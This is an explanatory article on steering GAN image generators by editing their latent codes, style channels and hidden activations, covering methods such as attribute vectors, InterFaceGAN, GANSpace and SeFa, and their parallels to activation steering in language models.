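# Steering GAN image generators by editing their internal representations, and what carried over to language models

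## What a GAN generator is and where it can be changed

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one of them, the generator, produces images that resemble the training photographs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. For some years GANs made the most realistic synthetic images, but users had little control over the output because the input is a list of random numbers whose meanings nobody chooses in advance. From 2015, researchers found that they could control the output by changing numbers inside a trained generator, without retraining it. They could make a face smile, remove the windows from a bedroom or put trees next to a church.

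Diffusion models have since taken over most image generation, but researchers still edit trained networks from the inside. In language models, they add vectors to the model's internal values to change what it writes, a practice known since 2023 as activation engineering. How much the GAN work applies to activation engineering depends a good deal on where in the network each GAN edit took place.

### Training

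The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, drawn from a fixed distribution, and outputs an image G(z). The second network, the discriminator D, takes an image x and outputs one number, D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a real training image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on a single quantity, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

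min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images, the second over random z. Training alternates between two steps. The first takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts D's weights to separate them better. The second draws fresh z vectors and adjusts G's weights, using a gradient that passes through D. This gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise D's output, and backpropagation turns it into changes in G's weights. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D's output for them is close to zero and the second term is nearly flat, so the 2014 paper recommends training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This has the same end point but gives stronger gradients at the start.

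With unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly and D outputs ½ everywhere. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach it. A generator can collapse, mapping many different z vectors to the same image. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) still lists collapse, failure to converge and vanishing gradients as the usual problems. Developers discard the discriminator after training.

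This basic objective contains no labels and doesn't require one coordinate of z to control smiling and another hair length. Any such order in the latent space is a by-product of training, and researchers have to look for it.

### From a vector to a picture

*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) lists the shape of every layer in NVIDIA's Progressive GAN, which makes this generator a good example of the process. The input z has 512 numbers, which the first layer turns into 512 grids of 4×4 values. Each grid is one channel, called a unit in the GAN literature. The values in the grid form that unit's activation map, with one value per region of the image.

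A convolution then computes 512 new maps from the old ones. Each value in a new map is a weighted sum over a 3×3 neighbourhood in all 512 old maps, passed through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same at every position, so the convolution needs 512 × 512 × 9 of them, about 2.4 million. Next, an upsampling step doubles the height and width of every map, and two more convolutions follow. This repeats until eight doublings have taken the maps from 4×4 to 1024×1024. Along the way, the number of maps falls from 512 to 16. A last convolution combines those 16 into red, green and blue.

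In Progressive GANs trained on pictures of rooms and churches, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found that hardly any unit in the first layer matched a recognisable object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and from layer 10 on the units matched materials, edges and colours. Their notation is useful for everything that follows. Cut the generator at some layer and call that layer's activations r. The layers before the cut compute r = h(z), the layers after it compute x = f(r), and the whole generator is

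x = f(h(z)).

Since f builds the picture from r alone, r must contain whatever is needed to draw any tree in the picture. It is an open question whether r encodes the tree in a few units or spreads it across all of them. The answer determines whether anyone can change the tree separately from the rest of the picture.

The formula also shows the three basic ways to edit the generator's output. Replacing z with z′ changes the image to f(h(z′)). Keeping z but replacing r with r′ changes it to f(r′). Changing the weights alters f or h, so it affects every image the generator makes afterward.

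### The generators in the later experiments

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN, the oldest of these generators, in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They set out design rules that kept convolutional GANs stable in most of the settings they tested. Their generator for bedroom pictures takes a z of 100 numbers and turns it into a 64×64 image with four upsampling convolutions.

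Progressive GAN has the plain layout described above. It is named for its training schedule, in which both networks start at 4×4 pixels and get new layers as the resolution rises. This schedule let Karras and colleagues train on 30,000 portraits at 1024×1024.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates images of any category in ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and takes the category as a second input. BigGAN splits z (120 to 160 numbers, depending on resolution) into pieces of 20 and feeds them in at successive depths, where they help set the scale and offset of each channel. Because later layers receive parts of z directly, the image depends on z as well as r, and the formula becomes f(r, z).

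StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), goes further and no longer feeds z into the first layer. The convolutions start from a learned constant, a 4×4 block with 512 channels that is the same for every image. A separate mapping network of eight layers turns z into w, another vector of 512 numbers. At each of the 18 layers of the image-making part, a learned linear transformation (plus a constant) turns w into a "style", which is a scale and an offset for every channel. The layer normalises each activation map to mean zero and standard deviation one, then multiplies it by its scale and adds its offset. The normalisation removes the statistics left by the previous style, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it. Random noise, added pixel by pixel, supplies details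 such as the exact placement of hairs.

Because w enters at every layer, the generator can use one face's w at some layers and another's at the rest. When Karras and colleagues used the second face's w at the 4×4 and 8×8 layers, the image took its pose, face shape and eyeglasses from that face. With the second face's w at 16×16 and 32×32, the image took smaller facial features from it and whether the eyes were open. At the finest layers, it took mostly colour.

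Mapping z to w also reduces entanglement, where an edit meant for one property changes others. Because z has a fixed distribution, if the training photographs contain no long-haired men, no region of z should produce them, and the map from z to hair length and sex has to curve to exclude that combination. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so the mapping network can undo this curvature. The StyleGAN team tested this by fitting flat boundaries in each latent space for 40 facial attributes and measuring how much uncertainty about the attributes remained. Lower scores are better, and z in a traditional generator scored 10.78, while w in StyleGAN scored 3.79. When the team added a mapping network to the traditional generator, its w scored 6.52 and the score for its z rose to 170.29. The team devised the score itself, and it covers only attributes that a classifier can detect, but the second comparison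 is hard to explain unless the mapping network does the disentangling.

In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced blobs resembling water droplets in StyleGAN's images to the normalisation step, and removed it. In the new version, StyleGAN2, a style consists only of scales, which act on the convolution's weights. The network multiplies every weight that leads out of input channel i by that channel's scale s_i, then divides the weights leading into each output channel by the square root of their summed squares to keep signal sizes steady. It does this for every image without changing the stored weights.

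### Input code or activation

The table lists where one can intervene in a StyleGAN-type generator that produces 1024×1024-pixel images. The counts for per-layer w and style channels come from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020), which uses StyleGAN2. The other counts are for StyleGAN.

| Place | Numbers to edit | Direct reach of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| z | 512 | all layers, whole image |
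| w | 512 | all layers, whole image |
| w set separately for each layer | 9,216 | the chosen layers, whole image |
| Style channels | 9,088 | one channel of one layer, whole image |
| Activation maps of one layer | 8,192 (at 4×4) to 16.8 million (at 1024×1024) | one channel, at chosen positions |
| Weights | 26.2 million | every later image |

Editing z and editing r are different operations, even when the resulting pictures look alike. A changed z still passes through h, so if z′ is a vector that could have been drawn at random, the activations are ones the generator could produce without an edit. Editing r directly can create a combination of activations that no z would produce, and f was not trained on such combinations. Activation maps also have positions, which z lacks, so one can set a unit to a high value in the lower left corner only.

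Popular accounts often confuse changing a generator's input with changing its hidden layers, partly because the DCGAN paper did both. It did arithmetic on z vectors, and it also deleted hidden feature maps so that the generator mostly stopped drawing windows. The arithmetic became the famous result. The "smile vector", a direction in latent space along which a face starts to smile, changes only the generator's input. Some methods use hidden layers to find a direction but apply it to the input. For BigGAN, *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) found directions by analysing hidden activations, then translated them back to z and applied them there. For any GAN result, it therefore helps to check both where the researchers found the direction and where they applied it.

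StyleGAN's w is harder to classify. It is an activation by definition, because the network computes it with learned weights, but I think it is right to count it as a latent code. Apart from the noise, it is the only input to the convolutions that varies from image to image. It has no spatial positions and determines the whole image at once, and in practice people use it as a better-behaved z.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "In practice people use it as a better-behaved z, and it makes sense to count it as a latent code."*

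Style channels are closer to the activations. In StyleGAN2, setting s_i to zero removes channel i from the convolution's input, much like switching the unit off across the whole image. However, a style channel cannot be changed in only one part of the image, and because the network rescales the weights afterwards, turning one channel up turns the others down a little. Multiplying a channel by s_i is also equivalent to multiplying its outgoing weights by s_i, so the same edit can be described as a change to activations or to weights.

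Style channels isolate single image attributes better than the coordinates of z or w do. Wu and colleagues sampled 500,000 latent vectors from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, labelled the resulting images with classifiers for 31 attributes, and scored how close each coordinate came to capturing at most one attribute, with a maximum score of 1. The coordinates of z scored 0.31, those of w 0.54 and the style channels 0.75. They think w scored lower than the style channels because one coordinate of w changes the styles of entire layers, while a style channel changes only one feature map.

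### The residual stream of a transformer

Language models use a different network, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the position's current vector. These running sums, one per position, are called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

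A transformer language model can also be split into h and f. If r is the residual stream at all positions after some layer, the remaining layers compute their prediction from r alone. In this respect a transformer is more like Progressive GAN than StyleGAN, where later layers also receive w directly. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream during the run is an edit to r. The closest equivalent to editing z is changing the prompt.

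The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a vector computed at one layer has the right size to be added at another, whereas a GAN's layers differ in the number and size of their feature maps. A GAN also generates an image in one pass, while a language model runs a pass for every token. Each token written during an edit becomes part of the input to later passes, so the edit can still affect the text after it has stopped.

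## Computing a direction from labelled examples

Whichever space one edits, one needs a vector that changes the chosen attribute. The oldest recipe derives it from examples:

1. Collect images with the attribute, say smiling faces, and images without it.
2. Obtain each image's vector in the space where the edit will take place.
3. Average the vectors in each group and subtract: d = mean(with) − mean(without).
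4. Take the vector v of a new image and have the generator draw v + αd. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α removes the attribute.

Any two faces differ in age, hair and lighting as well as in their smiles, so the difference between one smiling and one unsmiling face includes all of these. Averaging over each group shrinks the differences that are unrelated to smiling, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group size. It doesn't remove a property that tends to go along with smiling, however many images one collects. Most of the methods below try to deal with such correlated properties.

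### Arithmetic on faces

Radford and colleagues took the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". They tried the same arithmetic on the z vectors of faces that their DCGAN had generated. For example, the z of a smiling woman, minus that of a woman with a neutral expression, plus that of a neutral man, should give a smiling man. The results were unstable when they used a single face for each term, but the generator consistently produced the intended face when they averaged the z vectors of three faces for each term. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced a noisy overlap of faces, because eyes and mouths in different pictures don't line up.

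They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding steps along this vector to random faces changed their pose. The evidence for all of this is a few rows of pictures, and they did not report how often the arithmetic failed.

The DCGAN paper doesn't explain why one example is too few. Leftover differences in hair and lighting must be part of the reason, but vector length may matter too. The sum of three independent random vectors is about √3 times as long as each of them, so arithmetic on single faces gives the generator a much longer input than those it was trained on. The average of three such vectors is shorter than each of them by the same factor, so the sum of three averages is back to the usual length.

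### Attribute vectors and correlated labels

A plain GAN has no part that turns a photograph into a z, so Radford and colleagues had to work with generated faces. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues removed that limit in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) by combining a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. In the hybrid, the decoder is also the GAN's generator, and training compares the discriminator's hidden activations for the original and rebuilt images instead of comparing their pixels.

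An encoder makes it possible to compute a direction from any set of labelled photographs. Larsen and colleagues trained on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, without using the labels. They then encoded the photographs and, for each label, subtracted the mean vector of the images without it from the mean vector of those with it. They called the result a visual attribute vector. Adding the vector for bangs gave people bangs that matched their hair colour and texture. They warned that the method would have trouble with labels that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their images, adding the vector for "male" also tended to add a moustache.

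White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, a paper that also proposed a spherical path between latent vectors, ran into this problem in public. He had set up an online service that used a smile vector to add smiles to people's pictures and remove them. When the service removed a smile, the face also became more masculine. White traced this to the dataset:

| Share of CelebA | Male | Not male |
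|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

By these figures, about 40% of the men and 53% of the women smile. (White's caption gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the whole set.) So women make up 65% of the smiling faces but only 52% of the unsmiling ones.

An invented example with rounder numbers shows what this does to the vector. Suppose that 70% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling faces are female. Suppose also that a smile always adds the same vector s to a face's latent code, that being female instead of male adds g, and that everything else averages out. If m is the mean code of an unsmiling man, then

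mean(smiling) = m + s + 0.7g

mean(unsmiling) = m + 0.5g

difference = s + 0.2g

The "smile vector" is the smile direction, s, plus 0.2 times the gender direction, g. Subtracting it from a face removes the smile but also makes the face somewhat more male, which is the problem White observed. Using more photographs would make the estimate of s + 0.2g more precise, but it would not remove the gender term. With the actual gender proportions in CelebA, that term is about 0.13g.

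White copied examples until the groups matched. In the invented case, this means repeating the smiling men until they make up half of the smiling group. The group's mean becomes m + s + 0.5g, and subtracting the mean of the non-smiling group cancels the g terms and leaves s. Copying a vector only gives it more weight in the average. It adds no information, so the mean for smiling men still depends on the few in the set. If a smile moves men and women in somewhat different directions, the balanced vector is the average of the two.

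Balancing works just as well when the correlation is real rather than an accident of sampling. Three quarters of the smiling faces in CelebA have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the unsmiling ones, so by the same calculation a smile vector computed without balancing contains about half of the vector for opening the mouth. After balancing, White could apply the two vectors separately and to different degrees.

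Balancing requires a label for the second property. CelebA has a label for blur, and White subtracted its vector to sharpen the soft images that VAEs produce. The images also became brighter, apparently because labellers were more likely to call a dark picture blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he couldn't balance it. He instead blurred a large set of training images with a filter, encoded both versions and subtracted the means. Since every image was in both groups, the groups differed only in blur, and the new vector sharpened pictures without the side effects. Contrastive prompts for language models, which are pairs of texts that differ in one respect, rely on the same kind of matching. Matching requires a way to add the property without changing anything else, and no filter can do that for a smile in a photograph.

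### Mean differences in hidden activations

All of these edits changed a latent code. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) instead took the difference of means in the hidden activations of VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They reasoned that because such a classifier ends in a linear layer, training must arrange the activations so that flat boundaries can separate one kind of image from another. If so, moving the activations along a straight line might be enough to change a picture from one kind to the other.

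"Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes" ran photographs with and without an attribute through VGG-19, recorded the activations at three layers, averaged them for each group and took the difference between the two averages. It then added a multiple of this vector to the activations of the photograph to be changed. VGG-19 can't generate images, so an optimiser adjusted the pixels of a starting image until its activations came close to the edited ones, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This took 20 seconds for a picture of 200 by 200 pixels and five minutes for one of 1280 by 960.

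Upchurch and colleagues noted that the vector can also change properties correlated with the attribute. If the people in one group are older, for example, the vector will age the person in the photograph. To avoid this, they chose new examples for each photograph, using only the 100 most similar images with the attribute and the 100 most similar without it. They measured similarity by the number of matching labels, such as age and hair colour, or by closeness in activation space where there were no labels. If they used too few images, the altered region didn't match the rest of the face, and if they used too many, the average mixed different kinds of picture. One face got a nose with two tips because the group contained heads turned left and heads turned right.

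Online workers compared Deep Feature Interpolation with the hybrid model of Larsen and colleagues on 38 photographs and six attributes, picking the result that showed the attribute better while keeping the person recognisable. They preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall. The ratio was lowest for ageing, at 4.6 to 1, and highest for eyeglasses, at 38 to 1. These ratios are weaker evidence about the two vectors than they appear, because the hybrid has to redraw the whole face from a compressed code and can lose much of the person's likeness before anyone adds a vector. The test was also limited to photographs of men, because the dataset had too few women.

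Unlike methods that use latent codes, this one depends on where features appear in the image. A moustache shows up in the average activation map only if it is in about the same place in every photograph, so Upchurch and colleagues had to align the faces first and couldn't rotate a head at all.

Even so, this is the closest early match to the steering vectors later used in language models. It computes a mean difference in the hidden activations of a network that wasn't trained for editing, and adds it to the activations of a new input. The main difference is that a language model runs its remaining layers on the altered activations to produce its output directly, whereas Upchurch and colleagues had to search for an image that would produce the altered activations.

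### Taking the direction from a classifier

An attribute vector can also classify images. White took the dot product of each face's code and the smile vector and used it as a smile score. On CelebA, this classified 87% of faces correctly with a VAE and 68% with a GAN that had an encoder. A convolutional network trained on the labels got 92%, and always answering "not smiling" would get about 52%.

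In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) instead trained the classifier first. Their method, InterFaceGAN, fits a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The edit is z + αn, where n is the boundary's normal, a vector of length one at right angles to it.

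To get labels, Shen and colleagues trained a network on CelebA to recognise pose, smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and used the network to score them. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the network was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They trained the SVM on 70% of these and tested it on the remaining 6,000, then on the 480,000 faces they had left out.

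| Correctly classified from z | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The upper row comes from faces chosen for being extreme, so the lower row is the fairer measure of how well a flat boundary describes the space. Some of the errors in the lower row must come from the recogniser, since it supplied the "correct" answers.

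The method also worked for a property that has no standard label. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly drawn faces by hand, fitted a boundary, and found that moving z toward the good side fixed many of the faults.

#### Removing a second attribute

The angle between two attributes' boundaries measures how entangled the attributes are. Shen and colleagues assumed that an attribute's score rises in proportion to n·z, the component of z along the boundary's unit normal n. Under this assumption, the correlation between two attribute scores equals n1·n2, the cosine of the angle between their normals, because the coordinates of z are independent and have the same spread. The attributes are therefore independent only if their normals are perpendicular.

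In Progressive GAN, the directions for pose and smiling were nearly perpendicular to all the others. The cosine was 0.49 between the age and gender directions, 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. The same pairs of attributes had similar correlations in the generated faces, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. The generator reproduced a pattern in the training photographs, where older men wear glasses more often. White had a similar problem, caused by his choice of photographs to average. Here the correlation is built into the map from z to faces, so drawing more random z vectors won't reduce it.

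Shen and colleagues removed the overlap by projection, which they called conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 and leave attribute 2 alone, replace n1 with

n1 − (n1·n2)n2

In an invented two-dimensional example, the normal for age is n1 = (0.8, 0.6) and the normal for gender is n2 = (0, 1). A step of length 1 along n1 raises the age score by 1, but it also raises the gender score by n1·n2 = 0.6. The formula gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). A step along this vector doesn't change the second coordinate, so the gender score stays the same. The edit is weaker, however, because a step of length 1 in this direction raises the age score by 0.8 instead of 1.

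To hold several attributes constant, one subtracts from the edit direction its projection onto the subspace spanned by their normals. Subtracting the projection onto each normal in turn gives the right answer only if the normals are perpendicular. In the published examples, making a woman look older no longer made her look male, and adding glasses no longer made the face look older. In one image with two attributes held constant, the hair blends into the background. Shen and colleagues suggest that adding a condition for the background might fix this.

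#### Where projection fails

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, repeated the analysis on StyleGAN. As Karras and colleagues had found, flat boundaries separated the attributes better in w than in z. Edits in w also held up better over long distances. To measure side effects, they moved 2,000 faces along each direction and ran the attribute recogniser on them again. In Progressive GAN's z, the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, the score for male by 0.35 and the score for eyeglasses by 0.08. In StyleGAN's w the three figures were 0.54, 0.03 and 0.20. Ageing no longer changed people's gender, but it did give them glasses. (The two generators had different training photographs, so not all of the change is due to w.)

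Projection can't remove those glasses because the normals for age and eyeglasses in w are already almost perpendicular, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. In 2019, Shen and colleagues described StyleGAN as having learned a direction for age that included eyeglasses but was at right angles to the direction for eyeglasses.

This would be impossible if scores rose in proportion to n·w. It can happen because the SVM finds a boundary that separates faces with glasses from faces without them, and the normal to that boundary need not be the only direction in which the generator adds glasses, or even the main one. A small cosine between two normals is therefore weak evidence that two edits are independent, and checking independence requires looking at the edited images. *SC2GAN* (2023) still describes eyeglasses and age as entangled in w, relates this to combinations that are rare in the learned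 space, such as men with lipstick, and proposes rebalancing the latent distribution.

StyleGAN makes it possible to isolate some attributes by changing w at only some layers. In Shen and colleagues' tests, changing the first two of the 18 layers produced most of the pose edit (0.42, against 0.51 with all layers), and changing the next two produced nearly all of the gender edit (0.44 against 0.45). The last ten layers hardly affected any of the five attributes. Age was spread over the third to the eighth layer, so it is harder to isolate this way.

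### Mean difference or classifier normal

Both methods start from the same labelled vectors, and they give the same direction in the ideal case where the coordinates of z are independent and normally distributed and the attribute depends only on n·z. The components of z perpendicular to n then average to zero in both groups, so the mean difference points along n.

In w and in hidden activations, the coordinates are correlated, so the mean difference between the labelled groups and the normal of a linear classifier can point in different directions. Suppose the first of two coordinates equals the attribute (0 or 1) plus random noise, and the second equals the same noise alone. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is exactly what the attribute changes. A classifier does best by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so its normal points along (1, −1). This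 direction detects the attribute perfectly, but editing along it also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the attribute.

The mean difference also needs less data. It has nothing to tune, and Radford and colleagues got usable results from three or four faces per group. In a space of 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 513 points however they are labelled, so a small sample only loosely constrains the normal, and the SVM picks the boundary with the widest gap. An advantage of the classifier is that low accuracy on held-out examples can reveal a problem before any editing begins. The mean difference yields a vector even for a meaningless split, but one can test it on held-out examples too, as White's smile score shows.

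Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of confounds directly in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*. They generated a million faces with Progressive GAN and half a million with StyleGAN, and used a recogniser to label them for glasses, gender, smiling and age. These four labels allow 16 combinations. They drew 1,000 faces, split about equally among the combinations, and took the mean difference. For comparison, they fitted InterFaceGAN's SVM to a sample drawn without balancing. The table shows the average change in the recogniser's scores after a step of fixed length along each "glasses" direction.

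| Space | Method | Toward glasses | Toward male | Toward older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, z | SVM normal | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | SVM normal, projected | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Balanced mean difference | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| StyleGAN, z | SVM normal | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| | SVM normal, projected | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| | Balanced mean difference | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| StyleGAN, w | SVM normal | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
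| | Balanced mean difference | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In Progressive GAN, the plain SVM direction for glasses made faces more male almost as much as it added glasses. Projection removed most of this side effect, but also nearly a third of the intended effect. The balanced mean difference had slightly smaller side effects than projection and kept more of the intended effect. In w, there was little side effect to correct.

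The comparison changes both the sample and the estimator, so it doesn't show which one helped. Doubinsky and colleagues therefore also varied the SVM on balanced data only. The more they let it favour a wide margin over classifying every example correctly, the smaller the side effects became, while the intended effect hardly changed. With a very wide margin, the SVM's normal coincides with the mean difference, and this gave the best result. For editing, the simpler mean difference therefore seems at least as good as the SVM once the groups are balanced. The directions they found this way were nearly perpendicular to each other, although the procedure didn't require this.

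Balancing works poorly when some combinations of attributes are rare. When Doubinsky and colleagues raised the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 faces, there were too few faces for several of the 16 combinations, and the side effects increased sharply. Repeating the rare faces, as White had done, reduced these effects. Each added attribute also doubles the number of combinations that need examples. Projection avoids this because it needs only one direction for each attribute that should stay constant.

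Neither correction can remove a property that nobody has labelled, such as the brightness in White's blur vector. In both the InterFaceGAN experiments and those of Doubinsky and colleagues, the same recogniser labelled the examples and scored the edits. If it tends to misclassify heavy eyebrows as glasses, the direction will thicken eyebrows and those edits will score well.

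## Finding directions without labels

All the methods described so far start with someone deciding what to look for. They can't find a direction that erases a photograph's background, for example, unless someone thinks to collect pictures with and without backgrounds. In 2020, three groups instead computed a set of candidate directions from the generator alone, looked at what each one did to some images, and named those that made sense. The drawback is that a person has to do the naming, and some directions have no simple name. Sparse autoencoders and unsupervised steering vectors in language models have the same drawback.

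Choosing directions at random doesn't work well, because a step along a random direction tends to change pose, colour and background together. The distribution of z is the same in every direction, so it provides no basis for preferring one, and each group needed some other way to choose directions.

### GANSpace

Härkönen and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA on z would be pointless because z forms a round ball. In StyleGAN, however, the mapping network turns that ball into a cloud of w vectors that is longer in some directions than in others. The procedure is:

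1. Draw a million random z vectors and compute w for each.
2. Run PCA on the w vectors. This gives 512 directions, ordered by spread.
3. Edit an image with w′ = w + Vx, where the columns of V are the directions and x holds one slider value for each.
4. Move the sliders one at a time, look at the images, and name what changes.

The computation took about two minutes on a desktop PC. BigGAN has no w, so there the group ran PCA on the activations of the first linear layer. This gives every sample j a coordinate x_j along each component, but the direction lies in activation space and the edit has to go into z. To translate it, they fitted the vector u that best predicts z from the coordinate, minimising

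Σ_j ‖u x_j − z_j‖²

and then edited with z′ = z + αu. They also tried later layers, which gave less useful controls.

The leading components often mix several properties. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component turned the head but also changed the person's apparent gender. When Härkönen and colleagues applied it to only the first three layers, the head still turned, but the apparent gender changed much less. Another component changed age, hairstyle and lighting together, but changed only the lighting when they left out the first five layers. Many of their best controls pair a component with a range of layers. For example, the eleventh component changes hair colour when applied to two middle layers. A person has to find the right range by trial and error.

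GANSpace controlled BigGAN layer by layer, much as it did StyleGAN, by changing the copies of the latent vector z fed to later layers separately from the copy fed to the first layer. This worked less cleanly than in StyleGAN, presumably because BigGAN's training never mixes different z vectors in one image.

#### What the components showed

In all the generators the group examined, only the first 20 or so components changed the viewpoint or the layout of the picture. In the face model, the first 100 components accounted for 85% of the variance, and the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone. The group found that the values of w formed a single cloud, roughly bell-shaped along every component, rather than separate clusters, such as one for faces with eyeglasses.

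BigGAN's principal components were the same for every image category tested. This would be expected if the category only adds a constant to the first layer's output, because PCA subtracts the mean. Still, the same direction could have different effects, and one that made the picture bluer suggested winter in some categories and night in others.

Some side effects appear to come from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Other edits had little or no effect on some faces. The wrinkle direction aged adults but left children unchanged, and the lipstick direction barely changed men's faces.

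#### The comparison with random directions

To test whether the components were better than arbitrary directions, Härkönen and colleagues took one picture of a cat and varied its w in four ways:

| | Principal components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 8 coordinates, randomise 504 | Pose stays, appearance changes | Almost everything changes |
| Randomise 8 coordinates, hold 504 | Pose changes, appearance stays | Almost nothing changes |

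The right-hand column is unsurprising, since eight random directions out of 512 contain on average under 2% of the variance. The separation in the left-hand column is an empirical finding, because PCA guarantees that the first eight components contain more variance than any other eight perpendicular directions, but not that this variance is pose. The separation was less clean for faces, where randomising the first components also changed the person's identity.

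All of this evidence consists of pictures. The group also picked edits by hand to match those of supervised methods, including InterFaceGAN, and judged its own edits similar but slightly more entangled.

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, criticised the version of the method that works on activations because it flattens a stack of activation maps into one long vector before running PCA, which discards the difference between a channel and a position. PCA on w avoids this problem because w has no positions. Oldfield and colleagues instead computed separate components for channels, height and width. Changes along the channel components mostly affected style, such as hair or skin colour, and largely preserved pose, while the height and width components produced the main geometric changes.

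### SeFa

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found directions without drawing a single sample. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step that acts on the code, which in most GANs is a linear transformation plus a constant:

y = Az + b

Adding αn to z adds αAn to y, whatever z was. If An is zero, the edit does nothing. Shen and Zhou therefore looked for the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible. Maximising ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn while keeping the length of n at 1 leads to the condition

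AᵀAn = λn

so n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. At such a vector ‖An‖² equals the eigenvalue λ, and the k best directions are the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues.

For example, take A = diag(3, 1), the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. For n = (n₁, n₂) with length 1,

‖An‖² = 9n₁² + n₂² = 1 + 8n₁²

The squared length ‖An‖² is largest at n = (1, 0), where it equals 9, and smallest at (0, 1), where it equals 1. A unit step along the diagonal gives 5. The matrix AᵀA is diag(9, 1), whose eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) with eigenvalues 9 and 1, so SeFa returns (1, 0) first. In a real generator the eigenvectors don't line up with the coordinate axes of z, but the calculation is the same and takes under a second.

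GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN would give the same answer here. If z has a spread of 1 in every direction, y has a spread of 3 along its first coordinate and 1 along its second. PCA on samples of y ranks the coordinates in that order, and the regression then recovers the z directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same argument works for any linear first layer with a normally distributed z, so SeFa computes exactly the directions that GANSpace estimates from samples.

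The methods differ for StyleGAN, where A is the matrix that turns w into styles, stacked over the layers the user wants to edit. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as almost PCA on the weights, and GANSpace as PCA on the latent vectors. GANSpace therefore ranks directions by how far w usually varies along them, while SeFa ranks them by how much a step of fixed length changes the styles, even if w rarely varies in that direction.

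#### How well it worked

Ten annotators examined the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers, in five generators trained on anime faces, cats, cars, churches and street scenes. That makes 250 directions per group:

| Layers | Visibly changed the image | Had a clear meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 61 | 60 |
| Next four | 120 | 93 |
| The rest | 220 | 170 |

In the early layers, most of the 50 directions had no visible effect, and nearly all of the others made sense to people. The paper's caption swaps the number of directions that had a visible effect with the number that made sense, but then some directions would have had a meaning without visibly changing anything.

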